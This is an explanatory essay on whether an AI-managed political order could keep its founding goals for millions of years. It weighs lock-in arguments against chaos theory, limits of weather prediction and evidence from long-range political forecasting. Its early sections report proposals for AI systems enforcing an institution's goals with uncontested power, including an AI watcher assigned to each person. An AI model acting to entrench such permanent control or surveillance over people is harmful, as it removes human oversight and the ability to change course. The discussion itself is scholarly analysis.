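# Limits of Prediction for an AI-Managed Order Facing Novel Shocks

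## The claim that an AI-run order could last, and the argument from novel shocks

An AI-managed order is a political and economic system in which AI systems do most of the work of interpreting and enforcing the rules. No such system exists, but several writers on the long-term future think people could build one, and that it could keep its founding goals for millions of years. Human regimes fall because rulers die, soldiers change sides, neighbours invade, or a drought or new technology upsets existing arrangements. Advanced AI might remove many of these causes, partly by making the order very hard to destroy and partly by giving early warning of threats.

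The objection to the claim that an AI-run order could last is that if no forecaster, however intelligent, can foresee everything, the order will at some point meet a disturbance it has no plan for. It may then have to change its own rules to survive, and the power to change those rules also makes it possible to lose the goals they protect.

In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Leading figures at Meta and OpenAI publicly rejected that prospect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing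 human control over to AI*). Axios, which published the original report, stood by it.

### Lock-in and change-proof orders

Writers in this field usually discuss permanence as "lock-in". In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define lock-in of a feature of the long-run future as happening at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about that feature beforehand and much less afterwards. Their examples include two in which no regime stays in place. One is human extinction, and the other is independent groups sending waves of space colonists in different directions, after which nobody can coordinate them again.

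The probabilities in this definition are those a hyper-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations. Such an observer would still treat the weather as random. So an order can count as stable even if much of what happens inside it is unpredictable, as long as the feature in question persists throughout.

A change-proof order is a narrower idea than lock-in. Its designers have built it so that its basic goals and rules will, with high probability, never change. The argument from novel shocks counts against change-proof orders but does not affect much of the wider notion of lock-in. The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example of the wider kind in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He thinks that whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence arrives might shape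 the very long run, even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically.

It also helps to separate ends from means. Ends are the goals an order exists to preserve. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention several that a founder might choose: that people always make collective decisions democratically, that nobody uses certain weapons of mass destruction, or that a particular religion is revered. Means are the rules, plans and machinery that serve the ends, such as an inspection schedule that supports a weapons ban.

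### How an AI-managed order would keep itself going

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not assume superintelligence, which they consider unimportant to the argument. Their claim is about what people could build, and they say little about whether anyone will.

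Their case begins with how an institution stores its goals. So far, a founder who wanted a goal to outlive him has had to write it down, and a text can't hold enough to settle every new case. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a later technology created. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that understands the goal and can judge new cases. The stored mind need not decay, because comparing copies can correct errors. Suppose each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance of a given error. A majority vote among three copies is then wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. The chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of copies. For long computations, the hardware needed to hold the error rate steady grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

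All of this depends on errors being independent. A meteor that hits a computer corrupts every bit at once, and no code inside that computer can help. The authors therefore add that an institution could spread its information, AI systems and spare resources across the Earth, and eventually across other planets. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy it, and they judge natural catastrophes on that scale to be rare and survivable.

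A stored goal has an effect only if someone acts on it. Human regimes rely on soldiers and officials with aims of their own, and many coups succeed because such people take part or do not intervene. An institution that gave these jobs to AI systems with the right goals would no longer depend on human loyalty, and its staff would not age. Estimates of how much ageing has mattered differ widely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have held power only four years longer without ageing.

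A harder problem is that AI systems must learn to be useful, and learning can change their values even when they process everything correctly. Error correction does not prevent this, because it protects data only against faulty copying. As remedies, the authors suggest frequently resetting systems to a state that has passed thorough tests, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, taking majority votes, and restarting stored AI judges for hard cases. An institution sufficiently afraid of value drift could halt research and philosophy altogether.

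The last requirement is uncontested power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set the institution up and arm it. It could then run far more loyal AI systems than there are people and, if necessary, assign one to watch each person. They quote a 2022 price of about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly on the scale of a human brain, or about $88,000 a year per person watched, and they expect that price to fall a long way. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It could do this while still letting the population change the system by voting.

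Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, had given a shorter version of the case by asking which causes of social change technology could remove. He listed ageing, natural events and "chaos", by which he meant a government's limited ability to monitor and control what goes on, not mathematical chaos. He thought competition between societies was less likely to go away. He said he was "far from confident" in this reasoning.

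### How confident the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe their arguments about storage and resisting disruption as solid. They are less sure that AI systems could start with the intended goals and keep them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

Their confidence also depends on the time span. They are "especially confident" about millions of years on Earth, because an order could last that long while stagnating completely, and without growth or new technology it would meet few situations that might alter its values. Lasting billions or trillions of years is harder. The order would have to leave the Earth, which takes technology that nobody has yet, and it might encounter alien civilisations or physical events that a few centuries of science have given no hint of. Leaving aliens aside,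 they still think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. As a lower bound, they give a 20% probability that such stability is feasible. These are considered judgements, which they do not derive from a model or from data.

They make two concessions about surprise. Their main uncertainty about attacks on a dominant institution is cybersecurity, because a hack that would do little harm in a decentralised world might cause worldwide trouble in a centralised one. Calculations that assume copies fail independently would not apply to such a hack, since identical systems can share the same flaw. They also note that an institution that halted technological progress too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable, so the policy that best protects its values for a few million years could later destroy it.

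### Where prediction comes in

The case that an AI-run order could last depends mostly on redundancy and power, and very little on foresight. An institution with copies on every continent survives an earthquake even if nobody predicted when or where it would strike, and one with overwhelming force can put down an unexpected rebellion.

MacAskill restates the argument about AGI-enforced institutions and adds that advanced AI could process vastly more information, model complex systems more precisely and forecast further ahead, so leaders would be much less likely to lose their influence through a mistake. Diseases, floods and droughts have often overturned the existing order, but he writes that with enough technology "almost any environmental risks could be predicted and managed." He combines this with technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which every important technology has been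 invented and no new one can upset the existing order. Past regimes fell to developments they had not foreseen, and on his account a technologically mature regime would face far fewer of them.

MacAskill gives this claim only a few sentences and doesn't estimate how much further ahead AI could predict. The claim is also narrower than it may look, because diseases, floods and droughts are familiar kinds of event. A forecaster who predicted all of them perfectly could still miss a kind that nobody had thought of. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse do include destructive technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated among the dangers of a period in which AI compresses a century of progress into a decade. This doesn't flatly contradict his claim about stability, which concerns what might follow that period, but an order founded during the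 upheaval would first have to survive it.

If forecasting has firm limits, MacAskill's version of the case loses one of its supports. The version by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman is weakened less, but it still relies on some forecasting, because somebody has to decide which disasters to stock up for. Their procedure for keeping AI staff loyal also starts with testing how each system behaves after "foreseeable inputs". Where an input is recognisably unprecedented, they fall back on supervision by other AI systems. This is a sensible precaution, but it assumes that the supervisors can tell a good response from a bad one in circumstances that nobody has tested.

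### What permanence demands in numbers

The hazard rate of an order is the probability per year that it ends or loses its basic goals. If the rate is a constant *h*, the chance of lasting *T* years is e^(−*hT*). An even chance of lasting a million years requires a hazard rate of about 7 in 10 million per year, since *hT* must equal the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

| Time span | Hazard rate for an even chance of lasting | Hazard rate for a 90% chance of lasting |
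|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 7 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| 1 million years | 7 in 10 million per year | 1 in 10 million per year |
| 1 billion years | 7 in 10 billion per year | 1 in 10 billion per year |
| 1 trillion years | 7 in 10 trillion per year | 1 in 10 trillion per year |

An article on the website Resilience cites a study in which the average polity lasted 201 years, which corresponds to a hazard rate of about 1 in 200 per year. As a rough comparison, an AI-managed order would need a rate some 7,000 times lower to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not accept past instability as strong evidence against future stability, because AGI could remove many causes of instability. That is a fair reply, so the comparison shows only how large the improvement would have to be.

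A constant rate is also a simplification. The same article describes survival data from a larger set of states, in which the risk of ending rose over the first two centuries and then levelled off at a high rate, whereas an earlier study of 42 empires had found no effect of age. The rate might instead fall for an AI-managed order. MacAskill describes a process he calls lock-in escape velocity, in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to become secure for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Seventeen such stages cover a little over a million years. If the risk of failure were 10% at every stage, the order would have about a 17% chance of surviving all seventeen. If the risk began at 10% and halved at each stage, the chance would be about 81%, and further stages would hardly reduce it. The order's long-term survival therefore depends heavily on whether the risk per stage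 keeps falling as the stages lengthen, even though the last one lasts more than 600,000 years.

The same arithmetic applies to surprises. Suppose an order meets one serious unplanned disturbance every thousand years, or a thousand in a million years. For an even chance of surviving them all, its probability of failing at each one must be no more than about 7 in 10,000. The argument from surprise therefore does not depend on surprises being frequent or usually fatal.

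### The argument from novel shocks

A novel shock is a disturbance of a kind or size that the order did not plan for. An unknown date does not make a shock novel. A fire brigade cannot say which house will burn next, and a house fire is still exactly what it has prepared for. With that understood, the argument has three premises:

1. Some shocks will be unforeseen.
2. Some of these can be survived only by changing the order's own rules.
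3. A power to change the rules can also change what they protect.

The conclusion is that an order that cannot revise itself will not last, and that an order that can revise itself is not change-proof.

An order might prepare for storms and earthquakes in general, so the unpredictability of a particular storm or earthquake would not by itself establish the premise about unforeseen shocks. One way to refute the premise would be to show that a forecaster could identify every kind and size of disturbance that could threaten the order, early enough for preparations to help. Another would be to show that the order could prevent anything new from happening. Karnofsky imagines tightly controlled virtual environments, inhabited by digital people, that reset themselves whenever any key thing changes. Such an environment might contain no surprises, but the computers running it would still be exposed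 to shocks from the physical world.

Redundancy and power count most against the argument's premise that some shocks demand a change of rules. Stores, spare copies and overwhelming force help against many dangers that nobody has identified. If such general reserves, together with rules broad enough to permit any sensible response, could carry an order through every unforeseen shock, the premise would be false. Robin Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* offers some evidence for the premise. He observes that large software systems accumulate interdependences until each further change becomes difficult, that legal systems also tend to grow more complex and resistant to change, and that people eventually discard most large programs and write new ones from scratch. He leaves open whether a world government would decay in this way or renew itself, as whole industries and biospheres do. An AI-managed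 order could reset its systems to an earlier state, but software companies seldom find this useful for long, and a reset would restore only the order's fit to earlier conditions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman themselves expect a dominant institution to adapt each time it notices a mistake, but whether it could always do so without changing its basic rules remains in dispute.

An order may have the power of revision and never use it in a way that alters its ends. MacAskill makes a related point about lock-in, that people in control may be able to alter their society but never do so. A change-proof order needs only a high probability that its basic goals and rules stay as they are, so the premise has to mean that the power of revision carries a substantial chance of altering the ends over the whole life of the order. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it plausibly good for an institution to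 be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such an order accepts that its ends may change, so it is not change-proof in the strict sense. A refutation would instead need a procedure that can alter any of the means that a shock may make obsolete and has almost no chance of altering the ends. The hazard rate determines how small that chance must be. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk that the order collapses because it revised too little, plus the yearly risk that it loses its ends because it revised too much, has to stay below about 7 in 10 million.

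## Chaos and the physical horizon of prediction

The best-understood limit on forecasting comes from physics, and it applies to anyone who must measure the world before predicting it. A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but two almost identical starting states drift apart exponentially, on average, until they are no more alike than two picked at random. The classic example comes from *Deterministic nonperiodic flow* (1963), in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz solved three equations for a simplified convecting fluid and found that every solution was unstable in this way.

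No instrument measures a starting state exactly, so a forecast of a chaotic system gradually becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends. The forecast horizon is the point beyond which a forecast is no better than using the long-run frequency of an event, such as how often it rains in April.

### Why better measurement buys so little

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which a very small error grows. Formally, if a starting error δ has grown to *d*(*t*) after time *t*, λ is the limit of (1/*t*) ln(*d*(*t*)/δ) as δ shrinks to zero and *t* then grows without bound. While the error stays small, it is therefore roughly δe^(λ*t*). Let Δ be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast remains useful until the time *T* at which δe^(λ*T*) = Δ, which gives

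*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Measuring the starting state a million times more accurately lengthens the prediction horizon by ln(1,000,000), or about 14, Lyapunov times. Another millionfold improvement adds only another 14.

If errors double every day, as they roughly do in present weather forecasts, making measurements a million times more accurate extends the forecast by about 20 days. Extending it by a year would require measurements about 10^110 times more accurate, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

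Even this is generous, because the formula assumes a perfect model. *Predictability past predictability present* describes a common situation in physical science where no model of the available type is right, whatever numbers the forecaster puts into it.

### Lorenz's stronger result

According to the formula, better measurements always extend the forecast horizon, even if only slowly. But in 1969 Lorenz proposed that for some fluids, probably including the atmosphere, the horizon stays finite however small the initial error is.

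Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, uses a weather model to explain how prediction can have a finite horizon. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes and is accurate for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes lets it represent smaller eddies, but errors in smaller eddies grow faster. If they grow twice as fast with each halving, the first halving adds only 3.5 days of accuracy, the second adds 1.75, and so on. The total, 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + ..., never passes 14 days, however small the boxes get.

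The argument works only if errors spread sufficiently faster at smaller scales. *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives the condition. If the energy of the wind falls off as *k*^(−*p*), where *k* is the wavenumber (large for small eddies), the time an error needs to spread from one scale to the scale twice as large is proportional to *k*^((*p*−3)/2). When *p* is less than 3, these times shrink by a constant factor with each halving of scale, so their sum is finite. For *p* = 5/3, the value Lorenz emphasised, the factor is about 0.63 and the times add up to only 2.7 times the longest one. When *p* equals 3, every step takes equally long, so forecasters can again extend their range slowly but without limit.

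Lorenz's model put the limit of prediction at about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the main objection to the model's details, which is that Lorenz combined equations for two-dimensional flow with the 5/3 energy distribution. When Palmer wrote, no one had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have a finite prediction horizon. The case for a finite limit therefore rests largely on simulations.

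### How far ahead the weather can be forecast

The familiar two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to 1966 work by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days and extrapolated from there. In the early 1980s, Lorenz's *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* compared forecasts made on 100 consecutive days and concluded that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time.

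Later estimates are a little longer. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 calculation that cutting today's errors in initial conditions to a tenth of their size would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. When researchers start two detailed simulations from nearly the same state, the simulations stop resembling each other after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts cancels some random error and extends forecast skill to about 23 days. The estimates differ partly because the studies define the end of skill differently.

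Machine-learning models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. Most are trained on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next 6 to 24 hours, and they use each forecast as the starting point for the next. They contain no equations of fluid motion, yet they now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures of accuracy.

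Vonich and Hakim used the AI weather model GraphCast to test whether a better starting state could break the two-week limit. For 732 start times, two on each day of 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the difference. The adjustments cut the error in ten-day forecasts by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the start times, they used higher numerical precision and fitted the forecast to 32 days of later weather. Those forecasts met a common standard of practical usefulness for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for 33 days.

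A real forecaster could not have done this, because the method uses the weather that the forecast is supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim claimed that such starting states exist, and that the atmosphere is therefore probably predictable for at least a month at large scales. But when they gave the adjusted states to a second model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on the fourth day, when GraphCast's was 62%. Much of the adjustment must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

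The follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), weakens the claim further. Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost the same as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting state. With a separate correction for each day, the reduction was 87%. If changing the model works as well as changing the starting state, a good fit is poor evidence that the new starting state is closer to the truth. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit on prediction, and that they cannot tell where real improvement ends and overfitting begins.

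### Whether AI weather models contain the butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be unsuited to finding the limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran Pangu-Weather from almost identical starting states. In physics-based models, such small differences grow extremely fast at first, which makes the limit finite, but they did not in Pangu-Weather. Someone relying on that model would therefore wrongly conclude that the weather can be predicted indefinitely far ahead.

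Selz and Craig later tested six AI models against a physics-based one in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). Each model made five forecasts from starting states that differed by 0.1% of the current uncertainty about the atmosphere. In the most detailed physics-based simulation, a measure of the spread between the forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly around storms and heavy rain. None of the AI models reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast growth. In the others, the growth came from numerical noise, and in two models it vanished when the researchers switched from graphics chips to ordinary processors.

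Selz and Craig also varied the starting error. In the physics-based model, reducing the error lengthened the horizon steadily until the error was about a tenth of today's. The horizon then levelled off at 12 to 13 days by their chosen standard. Better observation could therefore still improve present forecasts, but not by much.

One explanation is that the AI models are accurate partly because they leave out the small scales. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps showed rapid error growth resembling the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. A model trained on coarse data can learn the average influence of clouds and eddies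 without simulating them, and so avoids the errors they feed into larger patterns. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a model to run backwards, and it recovered the weather 6.5 days into the past. Running the true equations backwards makes small errors grow rapidly, so the system the model learned must be considerably smoother than the atmosphere.

The evidence is thinner for models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four such models and concluded that they reproduce the fast early growth of small errors poorly. However, three of the four began with small-scale errors already near their maximum, so no further growth was expected. The conclusion rests mainly on the fourth, NeuralGCM, which began with much smaller errors that did not grow. Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect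 and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, calls the wider question still controversial.

Vonich and Hakim had suggested instead that small-scale errors hardly affect large weather patterns and that the AI models are right to ignore them. Their own later doubts remove much of the support for this view. Even if they were right, the horizon would only roughly double, to a month. The practical danger for an AI-managed order is overconfidence. If it estimated its warning time by running models like these with ever smaller starting errors, it could conclude that warning time has no limit.

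### The solar system

Other chaotic systems have far longer horizons. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every 10 million years, a Lyapunov time of 4 to 5 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to about 150 metres after 10 million years and to about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years.

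Beyond that, predictions can only give probabilities. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau published some 2,500 simulations of the next 5 billion years, each starting with a very slightly different orbit for Mercury. In about 1% of them, the orbit became elongated enough for Mercury to hit Venus or the Sun. Chaos in the planets' orbits is thus no obstacle for an order meant to last a million years, but an order meant to last billions could not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

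### What this implies for a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine a mind with unlimited computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature could calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that no physical mind could have such knowledge. Instruments have finite precision, outside forces disturb any system that is not perfectly isolated, and heat and quantum effects add uncertainty at small scales. Chaos amplifies whatever uncertainty is left. They conclude that some tasks have what they call a low ceiling, meaning that even unlimited intelligence cannot do them very well.

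This part of the argument is convincing, and it doesn't depend on whether the limit on weather prediction is two weeks or four. Heninger and Johnson are more tentative about people. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable, because single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. But they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether some non-chaotic level between atoms and behaviour stops small uncertainties from growing. If human decisions are unpredictable in this way, an order could not reliably foresee an assassination or a sudden defection, at least while people still made important decisions.

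### Averages and small pushes

An AI-managed order may not need to know the path of a chaotic system. Such a system can move unpredictably within a stable range of states, and it may be easy to estimate the share of time it spends in each part of that range. Heninger and Johnson accept this for relatively simple chaotic systems. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. For the same reason, climate scientists can say something about the 2080s although meteorologists cannot forecast next month's storms. A government that knows a severe drought happens roughly once in 50 years can store grain without knowing which year the next one will come.

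Forecasters can also tell when their forecasts deserve less trust. Palmer says they run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and judge how predictable the weather is by how close together the results stay. Aid agencies now send food and medicine ahead of a storm when the share of forecasts that include it passes an agreed threshold. *The real butterfly effect* (2014), which Palmer wrote with two colleagues, adds that the atmosphere shows the extreme kind of unpredictability only intermittently, and that such sets of forecasts can give warning of it.

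Heninger and Johnson point out that even the statistics of some chaotic systems change unpredictably, and that other systems can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start. Iowa State University's *Climate Predictability* quotes a 1970 description by Lorenz of systems that behave one way for a long time and then switch, more or less abruptly, to behaving another way for an equally long time. If a forecaster's records all came from one of these periods, the average they gave would be wrong for the next.

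A second reply is that sensitivity to small disturbances also lets a controller steer a chaotic system with small adjustments. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to do this. A chaotic system repeatedly passes close to regular cycles that it cannot stay on, because they are unstable. The controller waits until the system nears a desirable cycle, makes a small adjustment that brings it closer, and keeps correcting. NASA had already used a similar sensitivity in the 1980s to send the spacecraft ISEE-3 to a comet on very little fuel, with small, well-timed manoeuvres and the Moon's gravity.

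Control of this kind replaces one long forecast with many short ones, so the horizon matters much less. It works best where the controller can measure the system often, has an accurate model of how the system responds, and can apply corrections stronger than the disturbances it fails to detect. These conditions hold for a spacecraft but not, at present, for the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim substantially altered GraphCast's forecasts ten days ahead with changes to the starting conditions only about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the atmosphere's state. This suggests that small pushes could also have large effects on the real weather, but choosing the right push in advance is harder than finding it with hindsight.

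### Which shocks chaos hides

Chaos prevents long-range forecasts of when and where a weather disaster will strike and exactly how it will unfold. Two weeks' warning of a hurricane is enough to evacuate a city but far too little to build a sea wall, so the order would have to plan its sea walls from how often hurricanes occur. Chaos affects slow changes less. Astronomers can follow the gradual brightening of the Sun over hundreds of millions of years, and an asteroid's path is usually predictable for decades, unless a close pass by a planet magnifies small errors in its estimated orbit.

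MacAskill's claim that an advanced order could predict and manage almost any environmental risk therefore overstates how much such an order could predict, but may still be right about management. Most of the unpredictability that meteorologists have measured is in the timing and course of familiar kinds of weather, so it gives little support to the premise about unforeseen shocks.

Social shocks are harder to judge. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, note that interactions within a complex system can amplify a disturbance or damp it. Researchers may be able to work out the general pattern of responses but not the size of the response to a particular disturbance. A bank failure or a local protest might pass unnoticed or bring down a government. Nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for a society as meteorologists have for models of the atmosphere, so putting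 a social forecast horizon in weeks or years would be guesswork.

Chaos can produce shocks that are novel in kind or size. A small event may set off a chain of consequences that nobody had thought to plan for, or several familiar disasters may coincide and exceed the order's reserves. The most serious case is probably the abrupt switch that Lorenz described, because it would make the order's estimates of how often disasters happen wrong as well as its forecasts. For example, grain stores sized for one bad harvest in 50 years would soon run out in a climate that produced one every five.

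## How forecast accuracy falls with time, and how far better forecasters could see

Researchers have collected and scored political forecasts since the 1980s. The results give some idea of how quickly human accuracy falls as people forecast further ahead, though nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for politics. Recent tournaments compare AI systems with people on forecasts over weeks or months. An AI-managed order would need to forecast decades and centuries ahead, and there is much less evidence about forecasts that long.

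### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *f*, the score is (*f* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasters can easily get good scores on rare events. Suppose that 12 of 100 countries will acquire nuclear weapons in the next 25 years. A forecaster who says 0% for every country scores 0.12 on average, and one who says 12% for every country scores about 0.11. Both scores are much better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%, but neither forecaster can tell which countries are more likely to acquire the weapons. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with the base rate, which is how often events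 of that kind happen. In this example, a forecaster who scored 0.05 would have about half the error of the one who said 12% for every country.

Base rates also change with the length of the forecast. If only 2 of the 100 countries will acquire the weapons within five years, a forecaster who knows only the base rate scores about 0.02 over five years and 0.11 over 25. Raw scores can therefore get worse over longer periods even when the forecaster is just as good at picking out the countries that will acquire the weapons.

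### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes in national borders.

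In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them states, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. In 1997, 34 people judged a similar list and 40 possible secessions and border changes. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group counted as nuclear specialists, and nine of the 1997 group as border specialists. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

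| Years ahead | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: specialists | Borders: base rate | Borders: generalists | Borders: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

These are average Brier scores, so lower is better. The base-rate columns are a demanding standard because they use the frequencies that occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

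The nuclear specialists only matched the base rate over five years. Their error was about a third of the base rate's over 10 years and about half over 25 years. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a state went nuclear and 9% to the others, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference on borders, where specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened, generalists gave 41%, and both gave 14% to the changes that did not happen.

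*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measured how well each group distinguished cases that came true from cases that did not, regardless of the base rate. The score is roughly the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that came true than to one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nuclear specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while generalists' scores on the same questions fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from about 0.86 to 0.75.

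Forecasts about nuclear proliferation and forecasts about borders therefore lost accuracy at very different speeds over the same period. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose commentary Tetlock and colleagues discuss, attributes the difference to how regular the causes are. A state needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders move for many unrelated reasons, and few people know the local politics of Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus equally well. On this account, expertise helps most when the causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them. Treisman also cites his own research on how economic development affects whether a country becomes democratic, where the distant future is easier to predict than the near future.

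The sample has serious weaknesses, most of which Tetlock and colleagues list. It is small, and participants gave each country about a minute's thought. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers picked questions they thought people could answer, and the period was fairly calm.

A further problem is that the questions asked whether something would happen at any time within 25 years, so events soon after the forecast also counted. Five of the 42 nuclear questions came true, one about India and two each about Pakistan and North Korea, which were on both lists. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, a year after the second set of forecasts. Only the 1988 question about North Korea, which tested a weapon in 2006, took more than about ten years to come true, and only four specialists made forecasts in 1988. The evidence that specialists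 could rule out unlikely candidates for 25 years is therefore much better than the evidence that they could foresee a particular event that far ahead.

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it to 100 years. On that curve, the nuclear specialists still beat a 50–50 guess after a century, while forecasters of border changes fall to that level just after 50 years. But a 50–50 guess is a very low standard for rare events, and the border forecasters had already lost most of their advantage over the base rate by 25 years.

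A good record on ordinary questions may also be weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other participants put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened, but if one had, they would have scored worse than the people they usually beat. Tetlock and colleagues point out that experts must score worse whenever they give a danger a lower probability than everyone else does and it then occurs. An order that picked its forecasters by their scores in quiet centuries might therefore favor people who underestimate the shocks that could end it.

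### Older forecasts, and forecasts a year ahead

In a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for a larger record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found he could learn little from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without a definition of how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources researchers found for the true figure differed substantially.

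Past forecasters also seldom gave probabilities. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who was 50% confident in each prediction, but a poor one for someone who was 90% confident. Usually nobody recorded a simple baseline for comparison, and often nobody planned to check the forecasts. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it ran into several of the same problems, and he advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

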